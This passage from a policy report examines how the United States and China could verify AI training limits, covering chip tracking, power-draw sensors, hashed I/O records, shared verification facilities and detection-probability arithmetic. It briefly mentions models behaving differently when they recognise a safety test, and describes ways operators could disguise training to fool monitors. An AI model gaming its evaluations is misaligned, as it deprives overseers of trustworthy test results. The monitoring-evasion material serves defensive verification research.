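American reversals are at least easy to see. A president who leaves a treaty normally announces it and may have to give notice, such as the year required under the Paris agreement, which gives other countries time to prepare. China could stop enforcing a training limit without leaving the agreement or repealing its domestic rule, and the United States would need to see inside Chinese data centres to find out. China could learn of most American withdrawals from the news, but it would still need inspections to catch an American company that cheated while the agreement was in force, or an American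 regulator that let it.

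## Technical research on verifying AI agreements

Researchers have proposed many ways for one government to check another's AI activity without relying on that government's own reports. Satellites, inspectors and staff interviews need little or no new technology. The methods that would reveal most about what a data centre is computing are still prototypes, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to cheat.

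### What inspectors could check

An AI agreement might require inspectors to find out:

1. where large groups of AI chips are
2. whether the chips are training a model or serving one, which means answering users' requests
3. how much computation a training run used
4. which model a company has deployed
5. whether that model passed the agreed safety tests

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared activity is what it claims, and that the country has no undeclared activity. The second task is harder because no single observation can rule out a secret training run. A report from Oxford, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), lists proving a negative among the main challenges, along with the tension between transparency and security.

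"We develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check, but inspectors could test the claim "this data centre trained no models in October". In a US–Chinese paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking specific claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections, audits and interviews would count as oversight, repeated computations and mathematical proofs as proof, and sensors, network monitors and chip features as infrastructure.

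The three approaches depend on a state with discretionary enforcement in different ways. Oversight depends on the access officials allow, which they can reduce at any time. Infrastructure keeps working between visits, but the host has to let foreigners install it and then not interfere with it. Proof depends least on officials' goodwill once an operator has committed to its records, although it covers only the computers that produced those records. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with authorities and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

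Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that rivals should build verification tools without waiting until they trust each other. Dong wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, partly because American institutions now write many of the standards for judging American models. This view is not Beijing's policy, but it shows that independent verification has public advocates in China.

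### How much each method relies on the host state

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they require. The table sorts the main methods the same way, starting with those that rely least on the host state.

| Method | What the host state must do | What it could show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Nothing | Large data centres | Deployed |
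| Chip tracking | Little for imported chips, a lot for chips made at home | Who owns the chips and perhaps where they are | Partly deployed, for export controls |
| Chip security features | Use approved chips and leave them intact | Location, software and model | Deployed commercially, but not secure against a state |
| Power sensors | Allow foreign devices in data centres | Training or serving | Tested on disguised training, in laboratories |
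| Network monitors and repeated computations | Allow devices, keep records and release samples | What the chips computed and with which model | Prototype |
| On-site inspection | Admit inspectors | Number of chips and changes to equipment | Deployed for other treaties |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Let employees speak freely | Any violation they know about | Deployed in other fields |
| Declarations and national audits | Report honestly | Whatever the state reports | Deployed |

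The methods that need the least help from Beijing also reveal the least.

### Finding the chips

Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images can reveal sites that use at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

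The limit in the agreement determines whether inspectors can accept this. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a set number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The next table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach a limit if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed.

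| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A small hidden site therefore poses little threat to a limit of 10²⁷, but it could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ within a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

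These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They used only public research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and follow them to a data centre. For chips that already exist, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million unaccounted for, which is still a lot. Tracking would also become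 harder in China as it makes more of its own chips, such as the AI chips SMIC manufactures for Huawei, because foreigners could not count them at the factory without Beijing's permission.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could also divide one training run among several smaller sites, using groups of about 5,000 chips. Governments could respond by inspecting smaller data centres, at greater cost, or by limiting how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. A slow connection would obstruct training across several sites, which requires a lot of outside communication, but would still allow the chips to serve text, which requires little. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit connections this way with minor changes to existing equipment, although inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

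### Measuring power

Once inspectors know where the chips are, sensors on the power supply could help show what the chips are being used for. During training, a chip regularly updates the model's weights, which changes the current it draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran seventeen models. Their software distinguished training, serving and other work with 97 per cent accuracy.

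They then disguised training as serving in four ways, testing the software on disguises it had not encountered before. It caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the update itself raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat would need more time or more chips.

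Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used chips' built-in readings of power, temperature and activity to identify training. Their accuracy was 98.2 per cent across nine types of chip, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. These readings are cheaper than external probes, but the operator's own software passes them on, so they could be falsified, as researchers suspected of the smokestack data from Chinese power plants. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs hardware that prevents such falsification.

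Inspectors cannot predict every way to disguise training, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 GPU while it was idle or serving a very small model, and treated anything that looked different as suspicious. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

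That false-alarm rate is excellent for a single chip, but it would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips. The method can also miss training without any warning if the operator interferes with the original recording, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely, in a building the host state controls.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation took place, because some calculations use more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden work an operator could fit into the uncertainty. Suppose the operator declares *D* operations, each of which could honestly use between *l* and *h* units of energy. Let *s* be the uncertainty about energy for cooling and other overheads, and *c* the least energy a hidden operation could use. Then

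*hidden operations* ≤ (*D* × (*h* − *l*) + *s*) ÷ *c*.

If *D* is 100, *l* is 2, *h* is 3, *c* is 2 and *s* is zero, up to 50 hidden operations could go undetected. If inspectors repeat some of the declared work and learn that it used between 2 and 2.1 units per operation, the limit falls to 5. The chip must also have enough time left to do the hidden work.

On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 1 because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the declared kind. Repeating declared work under the strictest conditions reduced the figure to 0.059, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips that is still equivalent to 5,900 chips working full time.

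### Records that an operator cannot rewrite

Power readings would be more informative alongside reliable records of what the chips did. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for this, building partly on the "digital perimeters" in the Oxford report. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that data can enter or leave a group of chips only through monitored cables.
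2. A device on each cable turns the passing data into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal the data.
3. The device sends the hashes to the foreign inspectors. The operator sees the same transmission and can confirm that it contains nothing else.
4. The operator stores the data, with a list of what each part was, such as an answer to a customer.
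5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.

The operator commits to its records with a hash before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. If it changes a record afterwards, the data will no longer match the hash. Sampling also keeps the work manageable, since 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

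This design covers only data that crosses the boundary. An operator could still run a secret calculation inside but would have trouble getting the results out. To observe training directly, inspectors would have to monitor the much faster connections between the chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but their paper does not test the design.

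### A shared facility for repeating computations

The sampled records would contain customers' conversations and company secrets, so no operator would let foreign inspectors take them away. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes putting a small sealed computing facility inside the operator's data centre. The facility would contain at least three groups of computers, one trusted by the host state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. None would have an open connection to the outside.

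Each group receives the same samples and checks them against the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If the groups agree, a short answer leaves the facility and both governments see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

Neither government has to trust the other's computers. If China rigged its own computers to approve a forbidden model, the American computers would give a different result. The facility can also use ordinary, untrusted AI chips for the heavy calculations. These chips receive the input but not the result the operator claimed, so they can match that result only by doing the calculations.

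The calculations have to match exactly, but chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A cheat could use such differences to excuse a false record. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that operators can usually avoid the problem by recording their hardware, their software settings and how many requests they process together. A program running on ordinary processors then reproduced calculations from several types of Nvidia chip exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much results vary without cheating, using models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, to detect someone smuggling a model out inside its answers.

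Both of these prototypes deal with serving models. Verifying a training limit depends most on reliable evidence about training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes such evidence as a direction for future research.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the shared facility unnecessary. These proofs show mathematically that a calculation produced a particular result without revealing the data behind it. The system overview cites a test in which proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through 2,048 pieces of text took 803 seconds on one chip, while the calculation itself normally takes less than a second. Researchers at the workshop thought proofs could keep pace with frontier models within some years.

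### Security features inside chips

Some chips can already produce a signed report of the software they run. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its software, and in some systems of the model too, and signs the result with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and compare the hash with an approved one. Companies use this technology, known as confidential computing, to protect sensitive data. In an agreement, it could show that the model a company has deployed is the one that passed a safety test.

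The quality of the test is a separate question. Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing models is still in its early stages, and Dong points out that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering timed signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches the server within two milliseconds of the request can't be more than 200 kilometres from it. But if someone extracts the chip's secret key, a different machine could answer in its place.

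All of these features require trust in whoever designed and made the chip. They also offer limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the hardware, which would include the host state. China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Washington would probably be just as suspicious of reports from a Huawei chip.

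Progress has also been slow. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still places the mechanisms that treaties need most, including meters and off-switches built into chips, at the research stage.

### Inspectors, employees and official reports

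Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and make sure that no machines leave a building. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. A host state could refuse entry, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. This rule would be useful where enforcement is discretionary, because outsiders would not have to work out why a state's officials had stopped cooperating.

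Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also start soon. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. In China, these programmes would work better against a company deceiving the government than against the government itself.

Declarations and national audits give foreigners the least protection. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that oversight arrangements in China, the United States and the European Union already include reporting by developers, but that such reporting cannot replace external oversight. A Chinese audit would also need an auditor with clear authority, and Asia Society finds that Beijing still lacks one.

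Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification: chip features, network monitors, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They describe these layers as largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. This reasoning is strong for cheating by a company or a technical fault, but weaker for cheating by the host state, which could keep inspectors out, disconnect the sensors and forbid interviews on the same day. Only the intelligence layer would be largely unaffected. Other governments would at least notice the sudden loss of access.

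### Protecting secrets

Both governments would worry that verification could help the other side steal models or learn about military work. The hashes and the shared facility are meant to prevent this by keeping confidential data inside the operator's building. According to the system overview, every additional facility is another place where secrets could leak, and there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the inspecting side.

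Power sensors could also expose secrets, since researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Less detailed measurements should reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their software worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings per second, so a treaty could probably require slow sensors without losing much accuracy.

### Models that anyone can download

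The use of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, is harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart explain that monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre, but this doesn't work once a developer has published them. An agreement would therefore have to apply before publication, by requiring checks on the training run or tests of the model.

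Publishing a model makes it easier for foreign governments to test. But others can also download the model and remove its safeguards, so a good test result applies only to the version a government tested.

### Trials in 2026

Two companies are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot that combines network monitors with repeated computations on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

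The other trial, described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, uses 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. It will check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat the system using a test plan that Lucid cannot review in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. This is sensible because Lucid would otherwise be judging its own system, much as the factories in Gujarat effectively judged themselves when they chose their auditors. The project is due to last 18 months. Lucid has published targets, such as estimating computation from power readings with an error of at most 10 per cent, but no results yet. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid also offers other researchers free use of a test area in a working data centre in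 California.

Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it cannot detect computers that the operator has not declared. Amodo's assessment of the whole field, which Lucid cites, found that work to secure the computers that repeat calculations and to install network monitors safely was not on track, and that attempts to break a system of repeated calculations had not begun.

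Neither company mentions a Chinese partner. Beijing would have little reason to let foreign equipment into its most valuable data centres if Chinese engineers had never been able to take it apart, and Washington would want to do the same with anything built in China.

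## Designing verification around discretionary enforcement, with worked numbers

A government that wants Beijing to accept a limit on AI has to decide which of these tools to insist on. Chinese enforcement has had four recurring weaknesses, and each calls for a different kind of check.

| Weakness | Example | What verification has to supply | What this could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies relapse after a campaign | Coal plants polluted as much as before within six months | Checks that continue all year | Permanent inspectors or sensors at the largest data centres |
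| Local officials falsify or withhold information | Underreported smog, contaminated milk | Data that bypass local officials | Readings that reach both governments at the same moment |
| Officials protect favoured firms | Cheap land for companies linked to leaders' families | Sites chosen by outsiders | Random draws from a full list of data centres |
| The leadership changes its mind | China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium | Early warning and a prepared response | Agreed steps that begin when inspectors lose access |

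Continuous checks are possible with existing technology. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, day and night until 2001. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates site visits as usable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. The labour required is a serious problem if an agreement covers hundreds of sites, but it matters less for the few largest data centres, which could each have a permanent team.

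Sending each reading to both capitals simultaneously would bypass local officials without letting Beijing edit the data. It would also prevent Beijing from later claiming it had not known about a violation.

Late reports, refused visas and sensors that stay out of service for weeks may give some warning that the leadership has changed its mind. Other governments need to settle their response beforehand, because debating it after the warning would lose time.

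### How much a clean report is worth

The numbers in this example and the next two are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a foreign government is 80 per cent confident that a host state is complying with an agreement. The host always reports compliance when it complies, and also does so 90 per cent of the time when it does not. After a report of compliance, the foreign government's confidence should be

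0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82.

The report has added about two percentage points, because a cheating host would probably have sent the same report.

Now suppose that the foreign government has its own check, which detects 70 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where there is no violation. If it finds nothing, confidence rises to

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.93.

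| Evidence | Confidence that the host is complying |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80% |
| The host reports compliance | 82% |
| An independent check finds nothing | 93% |
| An independent check raises an alarm | 22% |
| Two independent checks both raise an alarm | 2% |

A mediocre independent check is therefore worth much more than an official statement. But official statements can become more informative. If the host admitted 90 per cent of violations and claimed compliance in the rest, a clean report would raise confidence in its compliance to 98 per cent. Beijing could move in this direction by publishing cases in which its regulators caught a developer breaking a training limit, as the CAC already does for breaches of its content rules.

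### Inspecting ten sites out of forty

Suppose a country declares 40 data centres and inspectors visit ten of them each quarter, chosen at random. One site is breaking the rules all year, and inspectors always recognise the violation when they visit. They have a 25 per cent chance of finding it in any quarter. Over a year the chance is

1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68.

A 68 per cent chance of detection within a year may be enough to deter a company that fears a heavy penalty. But if the violation is a six-month training run, inspectors would find it before it ends only 44 per cent of the time. If inspectors recognise only 70 per cent of the violations they visit, the yearly chance of detection falls to 54 per cent.

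Inspectors could instead visit every site once a year in a fixed order. They would be sure to reach the guilty site, but its operator would know when to stop and when it was safe to start again. If the host chose the ten sites, the true chance of detection could be zero. The trials in Gujarat suggest a sensible compromise, in which inspectors pick some sites because they look suspicious and draw the rest at random.

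None of these visits would find a violation at an undeclared forty-first data centre. According to Baker and colleagues, the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the weakest part of the system, because a rational cheat will choose that part. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on supervising known sites than on finding hidden ones.

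Estimates of how many chips could stay hidden vary. *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint US–Chinese pause. The project thinks governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If about 20 million exist, some 300,000 would remain untraced. Together they could carry out 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the proposed training limits, in about three months at the speed assumed earlier. An owner with a tenth of them would need more than two and a half years. The risk therefore depends on whether one organisation could gather the missing chips, which a government could do more easily than a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for unexplained electricity use, though they note that a reactor like those on aircraft carriers might power a secret site off the grid.

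### Three layers and one switch

Suppose an agreement uses power sensors, network monitors and staff interviews, and each misses half of all breaches. If they miss for unrelated reasons, all three will miss the same breach only

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

of the time. But perhaps each layer misses half of breaches because, in that half, the host turns off the sensors, disconnects the monitors and cancels the interviews. The three layers then miss half of breaches together, and the second and third add nothing.

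The layers' failures would probably be partly correlated. Suppose the host blocks all three layers in 20 per cent of breaches, and each layer independently misses 37.5 per cent of the rest. Each layer on its own still misses half of all breaches, while the three together miss about 24 per cent.

An easy improvement is to treat an unexplained loss of access as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest for refused inspections. The host can then no longer escape detection by turning everything off. In the mixed example, the share of breaches that go unnoticed falls from 24 to 4 per cent. The host would blame a power failure or a security emergency, so the agreement should set a deadline for restoring access.

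### Detection has to come in time

The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its detection targets by estimating how long a country would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into part of a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An AI agreement needs similar targets, much shorter than the five years scientists took to report the CFC-11 violations.

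Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out such a target for a pause in frontier AI. Two rivals agree to stop, and the one that is six months behind secretly carries on. The leader keeps its lead only if

*time to detect the breach + time to restart < time the follower needs to catch up.*

If the follower began a secret programme at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original gap because much of its progress came from copying the leader, and there is less and less to copy once the leader stops. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could move faster the later it began. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if the programme begins one year into the pause, and to 5.7 months if it begins after two. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year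 later. Inspectors who visit ten of forty sites each quarter would take a year on average to find one, which is too slow from the beginning.

Gan also calculates how likely timely detection has to be before cheating stops paying. Let *C* be the value to a government of keeping the agreement, *T* the value of cheating successfully, and *R* the value of the open race that follows if the other side finds out in time and restarts. Cheating does not pay if the chance of timely detection is at least

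(*T* − *C*) ÷ (*T* − *R*).

With Gan's illustrative values of 2.5 for *C*, 3.2 for *T* and 1.0 for *R*, the answer is only 32 per cent, so verification that is far from perfect could still deter a rational government.

But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what Gan's two governments would pay for. The required chance of detection also depends on how much leaders value successful cheating. If one leadership came to value it at 4.0 instead of 3.2, the required chance would rise to 50 per cent, and the monitoring would cost slightly more than the agreement was worth. Foreign governments can only guess at these values, and where one person dominates policy, the values could change between two inspections. An agreement with such a state should therefore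 aim for a chance of detection well above the minimum.

Gan's result depends on the assumption that a follower overtaking a paused leader is a serious loss. In the same model, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends, so a government that cared only about getting there first could accept slower detection. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks several times faster would raise their cost by about the same factor, so it is worth deciding early how much speed is necessary.

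### Responding to an alarm

In the first example, one alarm left a 22 per cent chance that the host had done nothing wrong. Ending an agreement on that evidence would be rash, but waiting for certainty could mean waiting until the training run was finished. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. Ask the host for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts.
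2. Investigate the suspected site, company or employees more closely.
3. Demand more access than the agreement normally allows.
4. In an extreme case, demand that the operator turn off the suspected chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a series of ambiguous violations still has a cost.

A second independent check during the investigation would cut the chance of innocence to 2 per cent if it also gave an alarm, or increase it to about 48 per cent if it came back clean.

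Each step should have a deadline, or a cheat could use the procedure to gain time. Five days for an explanation and two weeks for each of the next two steps add up to 33 days. That fits within a catch-up time of 5.7 months if inspectors notice the breach quickly. Turning off the chips stops the suspected run, which gives investigators more time. If a run is nearly complete, the chips should be turned off first.

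If the evidence holds up, the injured government's obvious response is to suspend its own matching limit. Gan points out that this threat is believable only if that government would be better off restarting than continuing to wait. That may no longer be true once a secret run has given the other side a decisive lead, so the agreement should provide a second penalty, such as the loss of imported chips.

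An AI agreement should set its own, shorter notice period for suspension, because the default in treaty law is too slow. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a two-party treaty can suspend it in whole or in part if the other party seriously breaches it. But Article 65 requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency, and three months is more than half of the 5.7 months in Gan's example.

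Governments can also suspend an agreement in stages. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, the United States withheld its own data and inspections in several steps. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on deployed weapons. In an AI agreement, the injured side could start by restricting the other's access to its data centres, then raise its own training limit, and drop the limit only if the breach continued.

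A fair response also depends on whether a company or its government is to blame. Baker and colleagues propose that host governments report violations on their own territory, since they can usually find them sooner than foreigners. A government that reports and stops a violation is probably not complicit, while one that says nothing about a large and obvious violation may well be. The proposal suits discretionary enforcement because it would give Beijing a reason to act against the violator. Washington could promise not to suspend anything if Beijing reported a forbidden run and halted it within, say, two weeks.

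### Which promises are usable now

The easier a commitment is to check, the less it matters how the other state enforces its laws. The table ranks six possible commitments by how easy they are to check.

| Commitment | What outsiders would have to check | State of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the other side about serious incidents | Very little | Usable now |
| Share testing methods and test published models | Results, by repeating the tests | Usable now |
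| Declare large data centres or cap the number of chips a country owns | That no large site is missing from the list | Partly possible now |
| Test unpublished models before release | That the tested model is the one in use | Small pilots |
| Limit training | Every large group of chips, declared or not | A few years away |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Weapons and command systems | No workable method |

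Incident notices need little verification because a genuine warning helps the government that receives it, and a missing warning leaves that government no worse off. The danger is treating silence as proof that nothing has happened. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two countries would use their dialogue to set up the alert channel and share methods for testing advanced models. These are sensible first steps, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

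Rules that require an action are easier to check than rules that forbid one. A company can show that it ran a safety test by producing the records, but to show that it did not do something forbidden, it has to account for every chip. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of chips a country owns is between the two in difficulty, because inspectors would have to find the chips but would not need to know how they were being used.

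*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on training in data centres within a few years. It finds much poorer prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political barriers are severe. The leaders' November understanding on military decisions, one of the few promises they have made, is therefore the hardest of them to check.

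Governments could also agree now to slow specified kinds of AI development if certain warning signs appear later, as Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Candidates include a sharp rise in the use of computing power, AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, and models trying to manipulate their tests. This avoids an argument about how fast AI should develop in general. But outsiders could observe only some of these signs. They might notice a huge new data centre, but a company would have to tell them how much of its research AI was doing. A Chinese company or regulator that wanted to avoid a slowdown could withhold that information.

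### Would anyone accept such checks?

Technical methods can partly address an objection negotiators may have, that neither Beijing nor Washington would ever let foreigners this close to its most valuable technology. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran agreed code on private data without revealing the data to each other. This method also protects the inspectors, who may not want to show a developer their questions about biological weapons. Harack considers the technology good enough for ordinary commercial models but warns against relying on it to keep state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China.

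Protecting secrets would not settle who inspects sites with military links or who keeps the lead, two questions Friedman raises in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A pause that let China catch up would struggle to win support in Washington, while Beijing would see one that preserved a large American advantage as containment. Gan's calculations leave out part of this problem because they include the resources monitoring requires but not the security risk of being monitored.

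This objection is strong against training limits but weak against incident notices or tests of published models. Even with training limits, governments could exempt a few military sites if inspectors could confirm how many chips those sites held. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, other governments could probably accept 10,000 exempt chips, but not 100,000.

### Inspecting the United States

China would need the same checks on American companies. Its officials cannot assume that an American regulator will enforce a limit, since presidents have paused enforcement of inconvenient laws and the current accord with AI companies is voluntary. An American statement that all its companies complied would reassure Beijing as little as a Chinese statement would reassure Washington. Wagman likewise argues that if Chinese leaders suspect American laboratories are still advancing in secret, they have every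 reason to cheat.

The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the first START treaty on nuclear weapons involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its early years. But when Congress passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an American AI law contained the same clause, China would surely ask for one too, and either government could use it to keep inspectors away from the most important site.

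Even under equal rules, the United States would bear more of the burden. If inspectors drew sites at random from a joint list, it would receive more visits because it currently has more large data centres. Gan's model gives China another reason to insist on thorough checks in the United States. If the leader could turn a year of secret progress into a decisive advantage, its rival's time to respond would also shrink as the number of chips grew, and would run out before the leader's.
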